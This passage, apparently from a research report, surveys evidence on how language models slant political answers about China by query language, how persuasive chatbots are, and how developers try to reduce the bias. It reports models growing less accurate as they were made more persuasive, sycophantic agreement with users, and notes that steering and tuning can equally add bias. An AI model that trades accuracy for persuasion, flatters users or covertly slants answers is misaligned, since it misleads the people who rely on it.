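In most other large experiments, researchers instruct the model to change people's minds. The effects they measure are therefore probably larger than an accidental slant would produce.

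*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, those who talked to one of the leading models of the time were about 9 to 12 points closer, on a 100-point scale, to the position it argued for.

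A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, though the message was still clearly persuasive. Someone who reads a single slanted answer should therefore change their views less than someone who discusses it. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

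Facts and evidence were more persuasive than psychological techniques. Telling the models to supply information produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

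Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions by about 13 points, while elite debaters moved them by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, so it probably came from the amount of information in the models' messages. The models' lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

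If information is what persuades, a chatbot could influence readers without sounding like propaganda. An answer containing only accurate facts that favour a government might be more persuasive than one full of slogans. However, these experiments did not test answers in which the facts were selected this way by accident.

The table shows how much the effect depends on the instructions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different questions and scales.

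| Experiment | Participants | Instructions to the model | Effect soon after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | 299 Americans | Lean to one side | Budget shares changed by up to 6.6 points |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | 1,523 Americans | Behave naturally | None detected (−0.2 points) |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | The same people | Argue one side | 10.6 points more than natural behaviour |
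| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 British adults | Persuade | About 9 to 12 points for leading models |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 people, over four experiments | Persuade with information | About 13 points |

Other experiments also tested deliberate persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a study with 5,198 participants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for immigration. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four models from different American companies argued for immigration or against the minimum wage. Research on persuasion by chatbots has grown quickly, but most of it is of this kind.

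### The missing test in Chinese

None of these experiments had Chinese-speaking participants read a model's answers about China, and none compared the effects of answers to the same political question in two languages. The claim that the query-language effect changes opinions is therefore an inference from audits, which show that answers differ by language, and from experiments on other populations and topics, which show that models can persuade.

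The nearest experiment on two languages, *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025), had people write adverts in English and Spanish with help from a model. Those who used it first in Spanish were later less likely to have it draft text in English, although the English model was the same. Those who started in English used it more in Spanish afterwards. Experience in one language can therefore affect how much people rely on a model in another. A bilingual user who notices a suspicious answer in Chinese might likewise become more careful in English, but the experiment did not test political trust.

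It is hard to predict whether slanted answers would sway Chinese-speaking readers more or less than Americans. Readers in mainland China already know the government's account well, so another favourable answer may add little. Similarly, Fisher's group found that the conservative model did not sway Republicans any further on conservative subjects. Readers in Taiwan may know the official account less well, but many have firm views about Beijing and many other sources. The effect could be largest among people who know little about a subject and have no strong reason to distrust the answer, such as students in other countries who are learning Chinese.

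In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could collect a model's Chinese and English answers about China, translate the English ones into Chinese, and give each participant one version at random. Both groups would read Chinese, so only the content would differ. Asking participants for their views after reading and again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

### Does hiding the source make state messages more persuasive?

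Besides slant, Waight and colleagues worry that chatbots could make state media more persuasive by omitting the source of its claims, which they compare to laundering. A reader who sees an article in the *People's Daily* knows that the Party publishes it and can allow for that. A chatbot may repeat the article's claims without naming the newspaper, so the reader takes them for a neutral summary. Hendrix (2026) uses the same comparison in the title of a Tech Policy Press article, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. Neither source tested this effect on readers.

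The argument requires that people believe a message less when they know where it comes from:

gain from hiding the source = effect when readers do not know the source − effect when they do

Suppose a paragraph praising local elections moves readers by two points when it has no label and by half a point when it is labeled as coming from Xinhua. Hiding the source then adds 1.5 points. If readers ignored the label, hiding it would add nothing, however persuasive the paragraph was.

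Fisher and colleagues cite research on traditional media in which recognising bias reduced its influence. In their own experiment, however, participants who noticed the model's bias were not detectably less influenced by it. Openly partisan outlets can also persuade people. Fisher's group cites an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to switch to voting Republican. State-run media may also persuade without hiding their bias, since Waight and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan, Shao and Xu on how government-controlled media shift policy attitudes through framing.

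*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) is the most direct test of labelling a chatbot as Chinese. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds, on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Half read that the chatbot was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and half that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the participant's view.

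Participants moved from 25.4 to 35.8 on average on a 100-point scale, where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's side. Some of this change might have occurred anyway, because everyone started on the opposite side and the study had no comparison group that skipped the persuasive conversation. That problem affects both labels equally, though, and the label made no detectable difference to persuasion. The data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. For the surveillance topic alone, the ratio was only 3.5.

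The participants noticed the label. Before the conversation, they rated the Chinese chatbot lower on good intentions and integrity, but equally competent. This distrust did not stop them from accepting its arguments, which is evidence that hiding the source of a message would not make the message much more persuasive.

This evidence is only indirect, however, because the label named a company rather than a government and neither topic concerned China. An American has little reason to suspect a Chinese company of misleading people about whether social media makes them stupid, but a reader who learns that an answer about Xinjiang repeats Xinhua has a much clearer reason for doubt. The experiment also excluded 40 people who failed memory checks on details such as the chatbot's name and nationality, and it could not rule out a small effect of the label.

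Chatbots that search the web often cite the pages they use, so a reader can see that a claim comes from Xinhua. The laundering argument applies best to answers based on training alone, where neither the reader nor the developer can easily trace a sentence to a publisher.

Even if chatbots do not make propaganda more persuasive, they could help a government reach more people with it. Someone who would never open the *People's Daily* may read its account in an answer about Chinese elections. This reason for concern is simpler because it does not assume that people discount propaganda they recognize, though it does assume that the answer has some effect on them.

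### Small effects and repeated exposure

Research on political influence gives reasons to expect that effect to be small. Aldahoul and colleagues note that most attempts at persuasion have minimal effects, which fade quickly and occur mainly among people who know little about politics. In one study they cite, campaign adverts moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Another found that the average advert moved vote choice by 2.3 points in lesser-known American races in 2018 and by 1.2 points in 2020.

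A single slanted Chinese answer probably changes opinions by much less than the 9 to 13 points that models achieved when researchers told them to persuade. The answer is also often fairly balanced, and the user may have wanted help with an essay instead of a view. Outside an experiment, people can read other accounts or stop reading.

Repeated exposure could matter more. People may ask about a country many times over several years and get the same slant each time from similar models. Small effects might then accumulate, or readers might get used to the slant and stop responding to it. The experiments described here cannot show which happens, because each measured the effect of conversations held over a short period. Small average effects can also matter when very many people use the same few models, especially on subjects where they have no other source in their language.

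## Attempts to reduce the bias

Developers can try to reduce political bias by changing the training text, tuning the model or intervening while it is running. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares what it takes to change a model at each stage and how deeply the change affects it.

| Stage | Computing power needed | Difficulty | Depth of the change |
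|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Very high | Moderate to high | Fundamental |
| Tuning | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Running model | Negligible to moderate | Low | Superficial |

### Changing the training text

The most direct remedy would be to remove state-scripted text before pretraining or give it less weight. Blocking official websites would not be enough, because Waight and colleagues found most state wording on other sites. Blocking them would also remove a lot of other material, presumably including many routine notices about taxes, schools and court cases. Sites under gov.cn and one court website supply 1.65% of the simplified Chinese documents in CulturaX. Waiting until after pretraining is a poor alternative, since Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily undo the effect of particular texts without making the model worse.

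Filtering also cannot restore what censors have deleted. In the earlier hypothetical example of a national parliament, censorship left 350 independent documents in the national language, 50 of them critical, alongside 400 from the state news agency. Deleting the agency's articles would raise the critical share from 7% to 14%, still well below the 40% of independent documents that were critical before censorship. It would also remove more than half of the model's training text on the subject in that language.

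Removing government pages from the training data is a serious problem for languages with little text, because those pages may be the main source of local facts, such as the national vaccination schedule. Without them, a model that already tends to give the American schedule would probably do so even more often.

One way to reduce the bias is to add independent writing, if enough of it exists. For Chinese, the obvious sources are Taiwan and Hong Kong. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, an open collection of web text, and searched those that mention Taiwan for politically loaded terms. Of these documents, 14.5% of those in simplified characters used terms typical of Beijing, such as "Taiwan region", compared with 3.9% of those in traditional characters. Terms that treat Taiwan as a state, such as the name of its parliament, appeared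 in 4.5% of the simplified documents and 11.4% of the traditional ones. But the sample had twice as many simplified as traditional documents about Taiwan, and about five times as many overall.

Software can convert traditional characters into simplified ones, so a developer could add Taiwanese writing to the simplified text. According to Ko's figures, adding all the traditional documents about Taiwan would reduce the ratio of Beijing's terms to Taiwan's from about 3.2 to 1.6. The effect on a model's answers is uncertain, because more than 80% of the documents contain none of these terms.

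Taiwan's government has funded its own model, TAIDE, first released in 2024. Its developers trained Meta's Llama further on traditional Chinese text. Breeze's good results on regional vocabulary do not show how such models handle politics. A national model can also adopt its own government's views. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that governments in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have intervened in AI models or tried to develop ones that follow their political agenda.

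### Training for the same answer in every language

Developers can also tune a model to give the same answer in every language. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, do this by combining the probabilities that the model gives an answer in two languages. Ideally, the result is:

new p(answer) ∝ p(answer in this language) × p(same answer in the other language)^β

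The number β sets how much weight the other language gets. Suppose a model outputs "yes" 20% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Chinese when asked whether a country's elections are fair. The odds are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. With β = 1, multiplying them gives even odds, so the model outputs "yes" 50% of the time in both languages.

If the model is instead unsure in English but confident in Chinese, training closes the gap by spreading the Chinese answer to English. For example, if it answers yes 50% of the time in English and 90% of the time in Chinese, the odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. These multiply to 9 to 1, so after training the model answers yes 90% of the time in both languages. This could easily happen on subjects that state media cover constantly and English writers rarely mention.

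A developer can instead give one language more weight. In the same example, setting β to 2 for Chinese and ½ for English would lower the Chinese figure from 80% to 20% and raise the English one only from 20% to 33%. Liu and colleagues suggest such settings for bringing languages with little text into line with dominant ones.

The method was tested on nine models and 26 languages. On a general-knowledge test, it raised the consistency scores of five of the models by 2.7 to 10.6 points, from starting scores between 60.9 and 76.1. Accuracy in languages other than English also improved. These results are encouraging, but general-knowledge questions have correct answers, so making a model more consistent can also make it more accurate. Greater consistency may not improve a model's answers to questions such as whether a government is legitimate.

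The choice of training target also matters. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on reasoning problems so that its answers in every language match either its English answers or its combined answers in all languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) applied the second approach to cultural questions, and agreement across eight languages rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The simpler method of showing the model a few examples also scored well on some measures, but only because the model kept repeating the same answer.

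Waight and colleagues warn that companies could remove the language gap through extensive tuning or hidden translation without removing the influence of state media. Closing the gap would also deprive auditors of the comparison they use to detect that influence.

### Even-handedness outside English

Weeber and colleagues showed that training a model to be even-handed in one language can carry over to others, but they showed this only among Western languages, so it remains unclear whether training in English would also work in Chinese.

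*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a Qwen model that was trained with English examples not to simply agree with the user. In Chinese tests, the training reduced the model's rate of sycophancy on political questions from 98.4% to 62.3%.

Developers may not notice the remaining bias if they test only in English. Ko quotes Nvidia as saying it limited bias testing of its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model to "English-language inputs". When Ko asked the model whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the probability of a yes was 3% in English, 6% in traditional Chinese and 91% in simplified Chinese. The tuning data Nvidia lists for the model include data generated with Chinese developers' models, but there is no evidence that these data caused the difference.

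### Altered versions of Chinese models

Several companies have retuned Chinese models to remove political restrictions. The best-known result is *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 made by the American AI search company Perplexity. Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages and describes it as unbiased.

Outside tests were less favourable. In March 2025, China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* reported that the free version on Perplexity's service gave more nuanced answers in English, but that its Chinese answers had hardly changed. They still included the claim that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and praise for the government's record in Xinjiang. Compression may explain the Chinese answers. Perplexity's service ran a compressed version of the model until April 2025, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler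 and colleagues, 2025) found that restrictions returned in a compressed version.

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, its own altered version of DeepSeek-R1, in April 2025. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, report that the model answered 99.3% of about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 1776 answered 99.1%, and the original model answered less than half. Microsoft produced these figures itself and did not break them down by language. The figures measure whether a model answers, so a response that repeats the official position could still count as an answer.

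Ko's study measured refusals and stance separately. It compared Nvidia's Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with "uncensored" versions that other people published. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about the 1989 protests, and the uncensored version refused none. Ko then gave each model 16 pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan's status. A score of +1 means the model always accepts Taiwan's position and rejects Beijing's, and −1 means the reverse.

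| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, uncensored | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, uncensored | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Removing refusals moved Qwen toward Taiwan's position in all three cases, but the gap between the scripts did not close. The uncensored Qwen still usually agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, even in English. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no gap, so a general weakness in simplified Chinese cannot explain the results.

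All four models were heavily compressed, which may have affected their answers. The score also favors the Taiwanese government's position, as Ko states openly. Because the same standard applies to both scripts, the gap between them is easier to interpret than the scores.

### Changing the running model

The easiest remedy is to give the model instructions. Ko told the uncensored Qwen in four sentences that it was assisting a user in Taiwan and that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state. Its scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97, and the gap between the scripts almost disappeared. But the instructions supplied the answers to the test, so the result mainly shows that the model follows instructions. Ko expects that instructions asserting Beijing's position would work too.

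A service could also translate each question into English, let the model answer, and translate the answer back. The nearest evidence comes from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), which tested AI agents on non-political tasks in several languages. Preventing the agents from translating first made their behaviour less consistent across languages in three of the four models. The fourth had translated only about half as often as the others.

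Translating Chinese questions into English and the answers back into Chinese, without showing the user, would make the answers depend more on English training text. This could reduce the influence of Chinese state media, but it could also replace local facts with American ones. The translation may also add its own slant.

Another approach, *activation steering*, changes the model's internal state while it writes:

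h′ = h + αv

Here h is part of the model's internal state, v is a direction that separates two kinds of text, such as conservative and liberal, and α sets the strength of the steering. Gurgurov and colleagues tested steering on one Llama model in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish. A direction derived from English text shifted the model's answers in all five languages.

The side effects were much worse outside English. At one setting, steering toward liberal answers left the model without a usable reply to about 33 of the 62 political compass statements in Turkish, compared with 1.4 in English. Before steering, the Turkish figure was below one. With about half the replies unusable, a shift in the average score is not much of an improvement.

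*Bias Beyond Borders* reports that steering other languages toward English reduced both political bias and the differences between languages. The tests covered only models with about 7 billion parameters, and the paper acknowledges that using English as the reference may introduce English-centred bias.

The evidence for Chinese is discouraging. Ko found a direction that distinguished questions about Taiwan in traditional characters from those in simplified characters, but adding it to the uncensored Bolt changed the simplified score by no more than 0.03 at any strength that left the model working properly. A different direction, based on the stance of the answers, raised scores on new statements by 0.04 to 0.06, and reversing it at the same strength lowered them by 0.07 to 0.11. Anyone with a model's weights can therefore use the same method to add bias, a concern that Ball and Hackemann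 raise about tuning and steering in general.

### Should the answers be identical?

Giving the same answer in every language may impose one culture's views on everyone else. If the English answer is the reference, Chinese speakers get answers shaped by English-language writers. A consensus across languages is not neutral either, because it depends on which languages the developer includes and how many of them repeat the same foreign reports.

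This objection is weak for matters of fact. Whether soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989 does not depend on the language of the question. In traditional Chinese, the original Qwen was about equally likely to accept the statement that they did (57%) and its denial (58%), and respect for cultural difference cannot justify that. Where the facts are uncertain, as with the number of deaths, a model can give the same range of estimates, with their sources, in every language.

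Differences in values need a different approach. People can agree on what a government does and still disagree about how much freedom to give up for public order, or what adult children owe their parents. Training a model to give the same verdict in every language would hide that disagreement. It could also strengthen the American leaning that Haslett and colleagues found in both Chinese and American models. A better aim would be for the model to describe the main positions fairly in each language, though the emphasis and examples could differ.

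Many political questions involve both facts and disputed definitions. Whether China is a democracy depends partly on how its leaders gain power and partly on what "democracy" means. A model should give a consistent account of how the leaders gain power. It can also explain, in both Chinese and English, the Party's concept of "people's democracy" and why critics reject it.

Even some factual questions, such as when a child should get a particular vaccine, have different correct answers in different countries, so a model that gives the same answer in every language will often be wrong. It should ask where the user lives instead of guessing from the language.

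### Government demands for neutral models

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a US order of July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

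The order does not set a test for neutrality or mention the language in which a question is asked. The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap, because a model can pick up a slant from state media without anyone intending it. Such a model could still violate the requirement to be truthful, but only if its answers are false, and a selective answer can be accurate in every sentence.

A single standard of neutrality is also hard to apply across languages. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models given neutral requests about immigration wrote text that was 0.92 units closer to the case against immigration in English than in French. This difference does not show which text is neutral.

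Governments can also call the answers they prefer "neutral". For others to check whether a model meets a demand for neutrality, a government would have to publish the test questions, the languages tested and the largest acceptable gap between answers. Nvidia's Bolt would pass an English-only test on Taiwan's status, even though 91% of its answers in simplified Chinese were "yes".
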